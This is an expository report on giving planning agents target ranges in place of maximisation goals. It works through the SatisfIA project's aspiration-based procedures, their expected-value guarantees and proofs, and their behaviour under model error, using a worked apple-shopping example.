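# Target ranges and target sets as goals for planning agents

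## What it means to give a planner a target range

A target range is a goal that gives an automated planner an interval of acceptable values for some measured quantity, rather than a single best value. A thermostat that heats a room below 19 degrees and cools it above 22 has a target range, and so does a shopper with "two or three apples" on the list. Most work on planning, and on reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, instead gives the agent a numerical reward and has it make the total as large as possible. AI safety researchers became interested in ranges because an agent that pushes a number to its limit can do damage in the process, while an agent that may stop anywhere inside an interval can choose a milder plan. Whether it does so depends on how it picks among the acceptable plans. The outcome also depends on what "in the range" means, since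 the phrase has at least three meanings and a plan can satisfy one while failing another.

### The model and the measured quantity

Planners commonly work with a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, the probability of each state that can come next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent starts in an initial state and chooses an action, chance determines the next state, and this repeats until the run reaches a terminal state and stops. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, also require that the number of states is finite and that no run returns to a state it has left. The second requirement still lets an agent return to the same place, because a state can include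 the time, which makes "at home at nine" and "at home at noon" different states.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. It can be random ("walk with probability 5/6, otherwise stay in"). It can also have memory. For example, a shopper may buy six apples after a bus ride and three after a walk, even though the state, standing at the market stall, is the same both times.

An ordinary Markov decision process for planning also has a reward, which the agent collects step by step. Dima and colleagues leave the reward out. In its place they put one or more evaluation metrics, measured quantities that change by some amount at each step, and the sum of those changes over one run is the total. If the changes in a run of T steps are δ₁ to δ_T, the total is

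τ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T.

The arithmetic is the same as for rewards, but the number stands for something different. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) gives examples of evaluation metrics that nobody wants to maximize: the global mean temperature, a client's body mass and the position of the agent's right thumb along one axis.

Each run of a policy produces a total. The policy's expected total is the average of these totals over all possible runs, weighted by each run's probability. Much of the theory concerns this average, which may be a number that no run ever produces.

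### Three kinds of goal on one shopping trip

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer give a small example, which this report uses from here on. An agent at home can walk to the market, take the bus there, or stay home. Walking always gets it there. The bus gets it there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market, the agent buys either three or six apples and then goes home, which ends the run. The evaluation metric is the number of apples it brings home.

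If the goal is to maximise the expected total, the right policy is to walk and buy six apples, even if the household has no use for six.

Suppose instead that the goal is a single value, an expected total of exactly 2.5. No fixed course of action gives that, but mixtures do. The agent can stay in with probability 1/6 and otherwise walk and buy three apples, which averages 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. Or it can take the bus and, if it arrives, buy six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. It then buys an average of 3.75 apples when it arrives, which happens with probability 2/3, so the expected total is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

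Now suppose the goal is an expected total between 2 and 3. Both mixtures still qualify, and so do two simpler policies: walk and buy three (expected total 3), or take the bus and buy three (expected total 2). Heitzig, Dima and Fischer stress that an instruction to reach *at least* a certain value, which is associated with satisficing (settling for what is good enough), still allows the maximising policy. Walking and buying six apples would satisfy "at least two apples" but exceed the upper limit of "two to three".

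How much freedom each goal leaves can be put exactly. Ignore memory for a moment. A policy then comes down to three numbers: the probability w of walking, the probability b of taking the bus, and the probability q of buying six apples rather than three at the market. The expected total is

(w + 2b/3) × (3 + 3q).

Each policy can be represented as a point in a three-dimensional space with coordinates w, b and q. Only one point (w = 1, b = 0, q = 1) meets the maximising goal. The policies that average exactly 2.5 form a curved surface, and those that average between 2 and 3 fill a solid region. From a typical point inside that region, the agent can shift any of its probabilities slightly in any direction and still meet the goal, whereas from a point on the surface, nearly every such shift violates it. This freedom makes a range attractive to a designer who has other requirements for the agent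 besides apples.

Real instructions are more detailed than this. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer also describe a household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep about five in reserve. If x apples are left before the weekly shopping trip, the agent's target is to buy 21 + (5 − x). The range version allows two apples more or fewer. If three apples are left, the target range is therefore 21 to 25, and the household considers anything above 25 too many.

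Dima and colleagues intend target ranges, and their counterparts in several dimensions, as a middle course between other kinds of goal that do not involve maximising. A quantilizer draws at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected return. A decision transformer, a neural network that predicts actions, aims to make the expected return equal one value. An agent built on active inference, a theory from neuroscience, aims for a whole probability distribution over what it will observe. Dima and colleagues consider the first two too restricted for many applications, because both depend on a single number, and the space of all distributions too wide for much formal study.

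### Three readings of "in the range"

So far, "in the range" has meant that the expected total lies in the range. This makes the goal a condition on a policy, and one can check it before the agent acts.

The second reading concerns the actual total, which is the number of apples on the kitchen table at the end of this particular trip. Because chance affects this total, we can require it to fall in the range either in every possible run or with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent.

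On the third reading, a quantity must stay within the range at every moment of the run, not just at the end.

The first two readings come apart even on a trip this simple. For the range 2 to 3:

| Policy | Expected total | Runs that end with 2 or 3 apples |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, buy three | 3 | all |
| Take the bus, buy three | 2 | 2 in 3 |
| Stay in with probability 1/6, otherwise walk and buy three | 2.5 | 5 in 6 |
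| Toss a coin: stay in, or walk and buy six | 3 | none |
| Walk, then buy three with probability 4/5, otherwise six | 3.6 | 4 in 5 |
| Take the bus, buy six | 4 | none |

Taking the bus and buying three has an expected total of 2, which is acceptable on the first reading, but in a third of runs the agent comes home with nothing. The coin toss is worse, because its average is in the range but none of its runs end there. The fifth policy fails on the first reading because its average of 3.6 is too high, even though four trips in five end with three apples. The second reading implies the first only if the actual total is certain to be between 2 and 3, since the average of numbers in that range is also in it. If the total only has to be in the range with probability 80 per cent, neither reading implies the other.

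This matters little with apples, but Heitzig, Dima and Fischer give an example where it is serious. An agent is asked to restore the pre-industrial climate and is evaluated on global mean temperature. A policy that randomises, with the right probabilities, between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect meets the target in expectation. They call such a method catastrophic for safety and go on to build a better one, but they have to add something beyond the goal to do so, because the goal on its first reading allows such a policy.

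The first reading is still useful because averages are much easier to plan with, and because the average may be what matters for a task that recurs often. The household shops every week and its apples keep, so a surplus one week can make up for a shortage in another, as long as the totals do not vary too much. Under the policy in the third row of the table, the total for one trip has a standard deviation of about 1.1 apples, but the average over a year of 52 independent trips has a standard deviation of only about 0.16, so the yearly average will almost certainly lie between 2 and 3. The argument is weaker for a policy at the edge of the range. The bus rider who buys three has an expected total of exactly 2, so the yearly average will fall below 2 in about half of all years. The argument does not apply to a task that happens only once, like restoring a climate, because there are no repetitions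 to average over.

A change of metric can sometimes turn the second reading into the first. If we split the terminal state into "home with none", "home with three" and "home with six", and count 1 for a trip that ends with an acceptable number of apples and 0 for any other, the expected total of this new metric is the probability that the actual number of apples is in the range. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer point out this device for acceptable end states in general. They also describe conditions of intermediate strength, in which the expected stock after the trip is 26 apples, the standard deviation is at most 3 and the 5 per cent quantile is at least 10. The quantile condition means that the stock may fall short of ten apples in no more than about one run in twenty.

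On the third reading, the quantity must stay in the target range throughout the run. Suppose a household requires its stock to stay between 5 and 26 apples all week. If the bus fails on shopping day, when five apples are left and the household eats three a day, the bowl is empty in less than two days. Buying twice as many the next week doesn't make up for the days without apples. The same applies to total change. If a planet warms by three degrees and then cools by two, the total change is one degree. With a target range of zero to two degrees, this run meets the target on the second reading but clearly fails it on the third. When both readings refer to the same level and the end of the run counts as one of its moments, a quantity that is certain to stay in its range is also certain to end there, so its expected final value is in the range too. The converses don't hold, because an expected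 final value in the range doesn't guarantee that the quantity ends there, and ending there doesn't guarantee that it stayed there throughout.

People who write instructions rarely say which reading they intend. SatisfIA, the research project that produced both formal accounts, gives this example of a task for a climate-managing system: "keep global mean temperature in the range between zero and two degrees warming". The verb *keep* suggests the third reading, but Dima and colleagues prove their guarantee for the first. If half the runs under a policy end four degrees colder and the other half six degrees warmer, the expected change is one degree. Such a policy would satisfy the guarantee but defeat any sensible purpose behind the instruction.

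### Acceptable values and uncertain values

People also use ranges to express uncertainty about a value, and these are written the same way as target ranges. Suppose the agent knows only that the bus arrives with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. Taking the bus and buying three apples then has an expected total between 1.8 and 2.1. Better data on the bus would narrow that interval, but it would not change the target range of 2 to 3, which the household chose to describe what it will accept.

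A cautious planner will want the whole range of uncertainty to fit inside the target range, so its task gets easier as the target widens and harder as the uncertainty grows. The bus plan doesn't meet this requirement because it might average 1.8, which is too low. Walking and buying three doesn't have this problem.

### Where the idea comes from

Several fields came up with the idea of target ranges independently. In the mid-1950s, the social scientist Herbert Simon described a chooser who sets an aspiration level and accepts an option that reaches it. Goal programming, an operations research method from the same years, sets targets for several quantities and minimizes the deviations from them. Control engineers have long designed regulators to hold a temperature, pressure or voltage within a band.

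The use of target ranges as goals for non-maximising AI agents comes mainly from the SatisfIA project. Its leader, Jobst Heitzig, is a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) who worked on climate and sustainability until 2023 and then moved to AI safety. The team began with reinforcement learning but switched to planning with a known model when difficulties with the learning algorithms got in the way of studying the decision rules it was interested in. According to its public page, SatisfIA has about 15 part-time volunteers and is looking for funding. The page also states without qualification the project's premise that nobody should give a powerful AI system the task of maximising an objective function.

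The project has published little, mostly in 2024. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects five posts, the last from July 2024. Dima and colleagues' conference paper appeared the same year, and they issued a slightly corrected version in February 2025. That paper is still the only one on aspirations in the publication list of Heitzig's April 2026 curriculum vitae, *Dr. Jobst Heitzig*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). The "FutureLab" on game theory that hosted the project ran until 2024, and PIK says the lab's successor partly continues some of its research directions.

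Heitzig writes in his Future of Life Institute profile, *Jobst Heitzig*, that after "exploring multi-criterion satisficing" he now works on formalising human empowerment and disempowerment. (SatisfIA's own page describes its approach as fundamentally different from satisficing, so even the project's own terminology is inconsistent.) *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) presents some of the new work, including a learning experiment in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment of squares. Heitzig and Potham (2026) develop the theory further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They measure a person's power by how many different goals that person could attain, then combine the results across people and over time, with extra weight on those who have little. The agent is more likely to choose an action the more long-term human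 power it leads to.

More of this objective is always better, but the agent maximises it only softly, favouring better actions instead of always taking the best one. The objective fits poorly with SatisfIA's premise. Neither paper refutes the earlier results on target ranges, which are theorems and still hold under their assumptions. But the project that produced them has added little to them since 2024.

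## Planning so that the expected total lands in the range

An agent told to bring home between two and three apples on average must first check whether its actions can achieve that average. At each later decision, it must also know what average it still needs. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer handle both with one calculation before the run and a short procedure that the agent repeats at every step.

### Feasible ranges

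The calculation begins at the end of the run and works backwards. In a terminal state nothing more happens, so the future total is 0. For an action one step earlier, the planner looks at each state that could come next. It adds the expected change in the metric on the way there to the highest expected total that any policy can still achieve from that state, and it averages these sums by their probabilities. This gives the highest expected total after that action, and the largest such figure among all actions is the highest expected total from the state itself. With H for "highest", s for a state, a for an action and s′ for a possible next state:

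H(s, a) = average over s′ of [δ(s, a, s′) + H(s′)]

H(s) = the largest H(s, a) among the available actions

These are Bellman equations, the recursion that an ordinary maximising planner also solves. The planner solves them a second time with "smallest" in place of "largest" and gets the lowest expected totals, L(s, a) and L(s). The feasible range of an action runs from L(s, a) to H(s, a), and the feasible range of a state runs from L(s) to H(s). For the shopping trip they are:

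| Where the agent is | Action | Feasible range |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Buy three | 3 only |
| Market | Buy six | 6 only |
| Market | Any | 3 to 6 |
| Home | Walk | 3 to 6 |
| Home | Take the bus | 2 to 4 |
| Home | Stay in | 0 only |
| Home | Any | 0 to 6 |

If the agent takes the bus, it has a one-in-three chance of never reaching the market, so the market's range of 3 to 6 becomes an expected range of 2 to 4 (2/3 × 3 = 2 and 2/3 × 6 = 4).

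An agent can compute the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve without becoming a maximiser, because it uses them only to see where its own target lies between them. This also takes little computing, since the work grows in proportion to the number of combinations of state, action and next state, as Dima and colleagues point out.

Dima and colleagues prove that for any policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same expected total, so memory does not widen these ranges. They also prove that mixtures of fixed rules that assign one action to each state can achieve every feasible expected total.

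### Which values an agent can average

If the model is correct, some policy has an expected total of exactly e if and only if e lies in the feasible range of the initial state. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove this in a few lines. No policy can average more than H or less than L, by the definition of the two. For a value e in between, let

p = (e − L) / (H − L).

Before the run starts, the agent randomly commits to one policy for the whole run, choosing the maximising policy with probability p and the minimising policy otherwise. Its expected total is pH + (1 − p)L, which equals e.

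The proof is correct, but the policy in it is a bad plan. To average 2.5 apples, the agent buys six each week with probability 2.5/6, or 5/12, and otherwise stays home and buys none, so the household never gets two or three. The same proof produces the climate planner that chooses at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The proof only has to show that some policy exists, and the easiest one to write down combines the two most extreme policies available.

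Other fields use the same construction. *Double Duality* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning with constraints, proves that a set of achievable values is convex (contains every point between any two of its points) by having the agent pick one policy at random at the start and keep to it. The paper credits this device to Altman (1999). In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) use it as a method for learning to meet a target set. Their agent draws one policy before each episode from a mixture of policies, each trained by standard reinforcement learning to maximise a weighted sum of the measurements. When there is only one measurement, the weight is a positive or negative number, so each policy is trained to push the metric as high or as low as it will go. In their gridworld experiments, the target set also limited how often the agent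 hit a rock, but a designer who specifies only a temperature has no such protection.

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer consider a second simple plan, in which the agent tosses a weighted coin at every step instead of once. If the coin comes up "high", the agent takes the action with the highest H(s, a); otherwise it takes the action with the lowest L(s, a). On the shopping trip, the probability of "high" has to be about 0.54, the solution of p(3 + 3p) = 2.5. They object that it is unclear how to compute this probability in practice. That seems a minor problem in a model small enough for the backward calculation, because the planner can try a probability, work out the resulting average and adjust the probability until the average fits. Their stronger objection is that the agent would take an extreme action at every step and keep switching between opposite extremes, which makes it hard to predict.

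The agent may need to randomise to meet its target. Without randomness it has five plans for the trip, with expected totals of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so it can't average 2.5. In larger models, it can be very hard to find out whether any deterministic plan meets the target. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, show this for policies without randomness or memory. Suppose the agent first lands at random in one of n rooms, with probabilities proportional to whole numbers a₁ to aₙ, and then chooses between exit 1 and exit 2. It must leave by exit 1 with probability at least z/(a₁ + … + aₙ) and by exit 2 with at least the remaining probability. These two minimums add up to 1, so the agent must match both exactly. Without randomness, it therefore has to find rooms whose numbers add up to z. This is the subset-sum problem, which has no known method that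 is fast in all cases. An agent that may randomise can choose exit 1 with the required probability in every room.

A target range can also remove the difficulty. Suppose the agent starts with a plan that takes exit 2 in every room, then switches the rooms to exit 1 one at a time. The probability of exit 1 rises from 0 to 1, and no step is larger than the probability of the likeliest room. No step can therefore skip a range at least that wide, so some deterministic plan falls within it. This argument is specific to the example, but a range also helps on the shopping trip, where two deterministic plans fall in the range from 2 to 3 and none achieves exactly 2.5.

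This is useful in practice. Delgrange and colleagues note that randomised plans are hard to reproduce and therefore to debug, that people often dislike them in medicine, and that a manufacturer wants all copies of a product to have the same design.

### Carrying one value through a run

Heitzig, Dima and Fischer avoid the lottery between extremes by giving the agent a running target. The agent starts with the target e for the whole run. After each step it works out a new target for the rest of the run and remembers it. In state s with target e, it does the following:

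1. For each action, it moves e to the nearest value in that action's feasible range. If e is already inside, it stays as it is. This gives every action a target of its own.
2. It picks two candidate actions, an under-achieving one whose target e₋ is at most e, and an over-achieving one whose target e₊ is at least e.
3. It computes p = (e − e₋) / (e₊ − e₋). If both targets equal e, any probability will do, and the convention is 1/2.
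4. It takes the over-achieving action with probability p and the under-achieving one otherwise.
5. It carries out the chosen action and observes the next state s′.
6. It works out how far up the action's feasible range the action's target lay, as a fraction λ between 0 and 1, and sets the new target equally far up the feasible range of s′: e′ = L(s′) + λ[H(s′) − L(s′)].

Suitable candidates always exist. The action with the lowest expected total in state s has a feasible range that begins at L(s), which is at most e, so its own target can't exceed e. By the same argument in reverse, the action with the highest expected total is over-achieving.

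When the agent's overall target is 2.5 apples, the target is 0 for staying in, 2.5 for taking the bus, and 3 for walking, which is the lowest value in walking's range. If the agent picks staying in and walking as its candidates, it walks with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6. If it walks, it arrives at the market with a target of 3 and buys three apples. This plan is the first of the two mixtures from the original example and, unlike the lottery, never leads to six apples.

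If the candidates are staying in and the bus, p is 1 and the agent always takes the bus. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way up the bus's range of 2 to 4, so if the bus arrives, the new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way up the market's range. The agent then buys six apples with probability 1/4. If the bus fails, the new target is 0, the only feasible value. This is the other mixture from the example, in which the extra apples on successful trips make up for the trips that fail.

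A target of 3.5 lies inside the ranges of both walking and the bus, so the agent may choose between them however it likes. Suppose it tosses a fair coin. If it arrives at the market on foot, its target is 3.5 and it buys six apples with probability 1/6. If it arrives by bus, its target is 5.25 and it buys six with probability 3/4. A memoryless agent could get the same average by tossing the same coin and buying six with probability 0.4 however it reached the market. The agent uses memory because it makes the right probabilities easy to find one step at a time.

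The proof that the expected total equals e works backwards from the end. In a terminal state, both are 0. Now assume that the procedure meets its target from every state that can follow. After an action with target eₐ, the expected total is the average of δ + e′ over the possible next states. Substituting the formula from step 6 gives

average of [δ + L(s′)] + λ × average of [H(s′) − L(s′)] = L(s, a) + λ[H(s, a) − L(s, a)] = eₐ.

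The first equality follows from the pair of Bellman equations again, and the second from the definition of λ. In the state itself, the agent mixes two actions that meet their targets, so its expected total is (1 − p)e₋ + pe₊, which equals e by the formula in step 3.

Step 6 can omit the change δ that the agent has just received because the action's feasible range includes the expected change and the next state's feasible range does not. If only one state can follow the action, the new target is the old one minus the expected change.

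The procedure can still lead to extreme behaviour. Whenever step 1 has to move the target, the action's target ends up at an end of its feasible range, and an agent that takes this action acts as a minimiser or a maximiser for the rest of the run. For example, the walker with a target of 3 buys as few apples as the market allows, which is harmless in this example. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer suggest that the planner could compute its ranges from two more moderate policies instead of the maximising and minimising ones. This would narrow both the ranges and the set of targets that the guarantee covers.

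They also considered rescaling the target in step 1, as step 6 does, so that it would rarely land at the end of a range. They rejected this because it adds needless variation. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days, and its total should average one. If it moves the target only when necessary, it still aims for a total of one after either choice on the first day, and it ends up with exactly one apple. If it rescales, the target becomes 0.5 if it buys nothing on the first day and 1.5 if it buys one. The agent then has to toss a coin on each day, and half the time it ends up with no apples or with two.

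### From a value to a range

Heitzig extends the procedure to a target range. Let the current range have width w and midpoint m. The agent slides the range by the shortest distance that brings it inside each action's feasible range, or, if that feasible range is narrower than w, takes all of it. It then picks an under-achieving action whose range has a midpoint m₋ of at most m, and an over-achieving action whose range has a midpoint m₊ of at least m. It takes the over-achieving action with probability

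p = (m − m₋) / (m₊ − m₋),

and after the step it rescales both ends of the action's range to the next state in the way that step 6 rescales a single target.

Heitzig states the formula with the midpoint of the under-achieving action where the midpoint of the over-achieving action should be, which makes the denominator m₋ − m₋, or zero. His proof uses the correct version, so the error is only in the notation.

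For the range 2 to 3, staying in gets the single value 0, the bus keeps 2 to 3, and walking gets 3 to 4, the nearest stretch of the same width. With staying in and walking as candidates, the midpoints are 0 and 3.5, so the agent walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7. It reaches the market with the range 3 to 4, whose midpoint is 3.5, and buys six apples with probability 1/6. Compare this with the single target of 2.5 and the same two candidates:

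| How the trip goes | Target 2.5 | Range 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in, no apples | 1/6 | 2/7 |
| Walk, three apples | 5/6 | 25/42 |
| Walk, six apples | 0 | 5/42 |
| Expected total | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The looser goal has made the agent less reliable. It buys an acceptable number of apples in about 60 per cent of weeks, down from 83 per cent, and it sometimes buys six, which it never did when it aimed for 2.5. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average.

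That guarantee depends on the rule that no action's range may be wider than the current one. If the agent ignored the rule and gave walking its whole feasible range, 3 to 6, with midpoint 4.5, it would walk with probability 2.5/4.5 = 5/9. Every choice at the market would then be acceptable. Always buying six would give an expected total of 5/9 × 6 ≈ 3.3, and always buying three would give 5/9 × 3 ≈ 1.7. Both are outside the range of 2 to 3.

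The rule prevents this. Let w₋ and w₊ be the widths of the two candidates' ranges. If the agent's expected total after taking either action lies in that action's range, then its overall expected total lies in the mixture of the two ranges. The mixture has midpoint (1 − p)m₋ + pm₊, which equals m, and width (1 − p)w₋ + pw₊, which is at most w because neither w₋ nor w₊ exceeds w. Since the mixture has the same midpoint as the current range and is no wider, it lies inside the current range.

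The rest of the proof follows the one for a single value. In a terminal state, the only feasible range is the value 0, and the agent meets it. After an action, assume that the expected future total from each possible next state lies within the range that the agent carries there. Then the average of δ plus this future total lies between the averages of δ plus each end of that range. By the calculation for a single value, these two averages are the ends of the action's range. So if the model is correct and the initial target range lies inside the feasible range of the initial state, the expected total lies in the target range, whichever candidates the agent picks along the way.

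### Why the procedure always hits the midpoint

The guarantee allows the expected total to lie anywhere in the range, but the procedure always puts it at the midpoint. The following derivation is original to this report, not taken from Heitzig.

An agent in any state whose target range has midpoint m has an expected total of exactly m. The proof is by induction. In a terminal state, the range is the single value 0, and the total is also 0. For any other state, assume the result holds for every state that can follow. Step 6 rescales both ends of a range by the same linear rule, so it also maps the midpoint of the action's range to the midpoint of the next state's range. By assumption, the agent's expected total from each next state is the midpoint of that state's range. Applying the single-value calculation to the midpoint then shows that the expected total after the action is the midpoint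 of the action's range. The agent mixes two actions with expected totals m₋ and m₊, so its expected total from the state is (1 − p)m₋ + pm₊ = m. The argument does not depend on how the candidates are chosen.

A household that asks for two to three apples therefore gets a policy that averages 2.5, just as if it had asked for 2.5. The two simplest ways to meet the goal are to walk and buy three (average 3) or to take the bus and buy three (average 2), but the procedure can produce neither. A household that asks for at least two apples, which means 2 to 6 on this trip, gets an average of 4.

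Heitzig moved to ranges because an exact average still forces the agent into very precise policies, and that precision may make them dangerous. When the goal is a range, the acceptable policies fill a solid region. But his procedure only picks policies from the surface inside that region where the average equals the midpoint. The range only affects which policy on that surface the agent ends up with, as the table shows.

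An easy way to use more of the range is for the agent to choose any value in it before the run, by whatever standard the designer likes, and then follow the procedure for a single value. If it chooses 3, it can walk and buy three apples every week. However, it has to commit to that value before it has observed any of the run.

### Making a chosen action as likely as possible

Dima and colleagues leave the choice open for longer. They designed their procedure for several metrics at once, but it is fairly simple with only one. The agent first picks any available action, for instance the one with the fewest side effects, and then a counteracting action on the other side of the target. It shifts the current range into each action's feasible range, shrinking it where necessary. Instead of using midpoints to set the probabilities, it then gives the first action the highest probability that keeps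 the mixture of the two resulting ranges inside the current range.

Suppose the range is 2 to 3 again, the agent would like to walk, and the counteracting action is to stay in. Let w be the width of the range that the agent carries to the market, which then runs from 3 to 3 + w. If it walks with probability p, its expected total will lie between 3p and (3 + w)p, depending on what it does at the market. Both ends have to lie between 2 and 3, so p must be at least 2/3 and at most 3/(3 + w). The agent takes the largest value:

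| Width carried to the market | Probability of walking | Highest probability of then buying six | Possible expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2.25 to 3 |
| 1/2 | 6/7 | 1/6 | 2.57 to 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With the full width of the range, the agent can walk three weeks out of four, slightly more often than the 5/7 that the midpoints allow, and still has some choice at the market. If it shrinks the range to the single value 3, it can walk every week but must always buy three. The more latitude the agent uses to get the action it wants now, the less it has left for later decisions at the market.

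Dima and colleagues let the designer decide how to divide this freedom among the steps by setting a "shrinking schedule". Their example for a single metric multiplies the width by at most 1 − 1/T at each step, where T is the number of steps left. Over five steps, the width falls to 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5 of the original and finally to 0. On the shopping trip, with two steps to go, the schedule halves the width at home, which gives the middle row of the table. Shrinking the width by the same amount at every step is a natural default when the designer doesn't know which decisions will matter. If the designer knows that the important decision comes last, say at a market where the agent may meet a dishonest trader, they would want to keep the range wide until then.

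The agent's free choice also affects the probabilities. If it would rather stay in, perhaps because of heavy rain, and uses walking as the counteracting action, it may stay in with probability up to 1/3. At that limit it walks with probability 2/3, and if it buys three apples when it walks, its expected total is exactly 2. Under the midpoint rule it would stay in with probability 2/7 whichever action it preferred.

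The new procedure can exclude part of the target range when the next state depends on chance. Suppose the agent takes the bus with the range 2 to 3, and the schedule does not force any shrinking. Heitzig's rescaling turns this range into 3 to 4.5 at the market and 0 after a failed trip, so the possible expected totals run from 2/3 × 3 = 2 to 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. Dima and colleagues instead move a copy of the range, with its width unchanged, to the rescaled midpoint in each next state, and shrink it where it doesn't fit. This gives 3.25 to 4.25 at the market and 0 after a failed trip, so the possible expected totals run only from about 2.17 to 2.83. That excludes taking the bus and always buying three apples, which has an expected total of 2.

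They do this because rescaling a whole region, unlike a single point, generally breaks the guarantee when there are several metrics. Rescaling works with one metric, and a designer in that case could keep Heitzig's rescaling while choosing the probabilities as Dima and colleagues do. The guarantee would still hold, since the proof for a range requires only that the mixture of the actions' ranges lie inside the current range and that the average of the next states' ranges lie inside the action's range.

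In a supplement to their paper, Dima and colleagues describe another remedy. When a range extends beyond the feasible range, the agent can cut off the part outside it instead of shrinking the whole range. If the feasible range is 3 to 6 and the shifted copy is 2.8 to 3.8, shrinking the copy around its midpoint leaves 3 to 3.6, while cutting leaves 3 to 3.8. With one metric, cutting has almost no downside, so it looks like the better choice.

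### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the model gives the correct probabilities. Suppose the bus reaches the market in time on only half of its trips, but the agent believes it does so on two-thirds of them. The agent takes the bus, aims for 3.75 apples at the market and expects an average of 2.5. The true average is 1/2 × 3.75 = 1.875, which is below the range of 2 to 3. The error comes from the model and not the procedure, because with the correct probability the bus would have a feasible range of 1.5 to 3, the target at the market would be 5, and the average would be 2.5 again.

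The agent could also stay in with probability 1/6 and otherwise walk to buy three apples. This plan also has an expected total of 2.5, and the bus can't affect it. So two plans that look equally good in the model may differ greatly in how much they depend on the model being right. Neither procedure makes the agent prefer the plan that relies less on doubtful numbers, unless the designer adds a criterion for this to the step where the agent picks its candidates.

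A range gives some protection against errors in the agent's model, especially if the agent aims for the midpoint. The bus plan that aims for 2.5 has an expected total within 2 to 3 as long as the true probability of arriving is between about 0.53 and 0.8. Taking the bus and buying three has an expected total of 2 in the model, which is at the edge of the range, so the true average is too low if the bus is any less reliable than the agent thinks. The household that knows only that the bus arrives with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 can accept the plan that aims for 2.5, because its average is then between 2.25 and about 2.63. The procedure of Dima and colleagues may well lead to an edge, because it raises the probability of the preferred action until the mixture of ranges touches one. A designer who distrusts the model could leave a margin by giving the agent a narrower range than the household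 would accept.

The model's errors add up over longer tasks. At each step, the agent uses the model to estimate the average of δ plus the new target. For a single target value, the gap between the true expected total and the planned one is the sum of the errors in these averages over all steps, weighted by how often each situation arises. Errors in opposite directions cancel, but if the model slightly overestimates at every step, the true expected total can fall far outside the range.

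The agent doesn't notice any of this during the run, because it computes its new target from the model's feasible ranges and never from what it has received. Suppose it should bring home six apples from two market days, and the model predicts three apples per pack. It buys one pack on the first day and has a target of three for the second. If the pack held only two apples, the target is still three, so the agent buys one more pack and comes home with four apples. If it had subtracted the apples in its bag from the original target, it would have aimed for four on the second day and made up part of the shortfall. When the model is right and chance plays no part, both rules give the same targets.

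An agent could also learn what it needs from experience instead of relying on a given model, as in SatisfIA's early work. *Aspiration based Q learning*, the write-up of an internship project, reports promising early results in multi-armed bandits, where the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and its actions don't change the situation. In more complex environments, the method fell short and the algorithm had trouble converging. According to *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024), proposals for AI systems that are safe by design also contributed to SatisfIA's switch to planning.

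Dima and colleagues are more optimistic about learning. Their procedure needs only the expected totals of a few fixed policies (for one metric, the maximising and minimising policies), which ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate. They mention preliminary experiments with one metric that suggest the approach is viable, but give no figures. Learned estimates can still be wrong, however. An agent that overestimates what it can achieve by taking the bus will miss its range whether the estimate came from a faulty model or from too few trips.

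## Choosing among the actions that remain acceptable

Both procedures keep their guarantee whichever candidate actions the agent picks. The target therefore leaves some of the agent's behaviour open, and a designer can determine it with a selection criterion, a secondary score that ranks the available actions. Heitzig calls the use of this freedom the core question. He wants the agent to use it for safety, by favouring milder ways of doing its task.

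### How much room a target leaves

On the shopping trip, the policies that average exactly 2.5 apples form a surface, and those that average between 2 and 3 fill a solid region. Heitzig makes the same point for larger tasks. If a policy consists of d independent probabilities, the policies that average one exact value typically form a (d − 1)-dimensional slice with no volume, while those whose average falls within a range form a d-dimensional region with positive volume.

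We can calculate this volume for the shopping trip. If we draw the agent's three probabilities uniformly from all permitted combinations, the resulting policy has about a 35 per cent chance of averaging between 2 and 3 apples. The probability that it averages exactly 2.5 is zero.

This figure measures the share of policies that are acceptable, not how many of those could cause harm. Suppose buying six apples is harmful because a child in the house will eat them all and be ill. An acceptable policy rules this out only if its probability of buying six at the market is exactly zero. Such policies form one flat face of the acceptable region, which has no volume, so nearly every acceptable policy carries some risk of harm. If instead no action in the model can cause the harm, none of the acceptable policies carries that risk, but their volume is the same.

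The 35 per cent figure also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the designer lists walking twice, once for each side of the street, a uniform draw becomes more likely to select walking, though nothing about the trip has changed. So the counting argument shows that a designer can usually add requirements without giving up the target, but it gives no reason to think that an agent choosing at random among acceptable policies will choose a harmless one.

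### Scores for a single step

The cheapest criteria use only numbers that the agent already has. Let e be the agent's current target in state s, and eₐ the target it would have after action a. Heitzig's first criterion, the squared deviation of aspiration, is

(eₐ − e)² / [H(s) − L(s)]².

It is meant to keep the total from varying much between runs. If the agent mixes an under-achieving action with target e₋ and an over-achieving one with target e₊, the variance of the total is at least

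(1 − p)(e₋ − e)² + p(e₊ − e)²,

so candidates with targets close to e keep this minimum low. For target ranges and sets, Dima and colleagues suggest the Hausdorff distance between the current target and the action's target. For two ranges, this is the gap between their lower ends or between their upper ends, whichever is larger.

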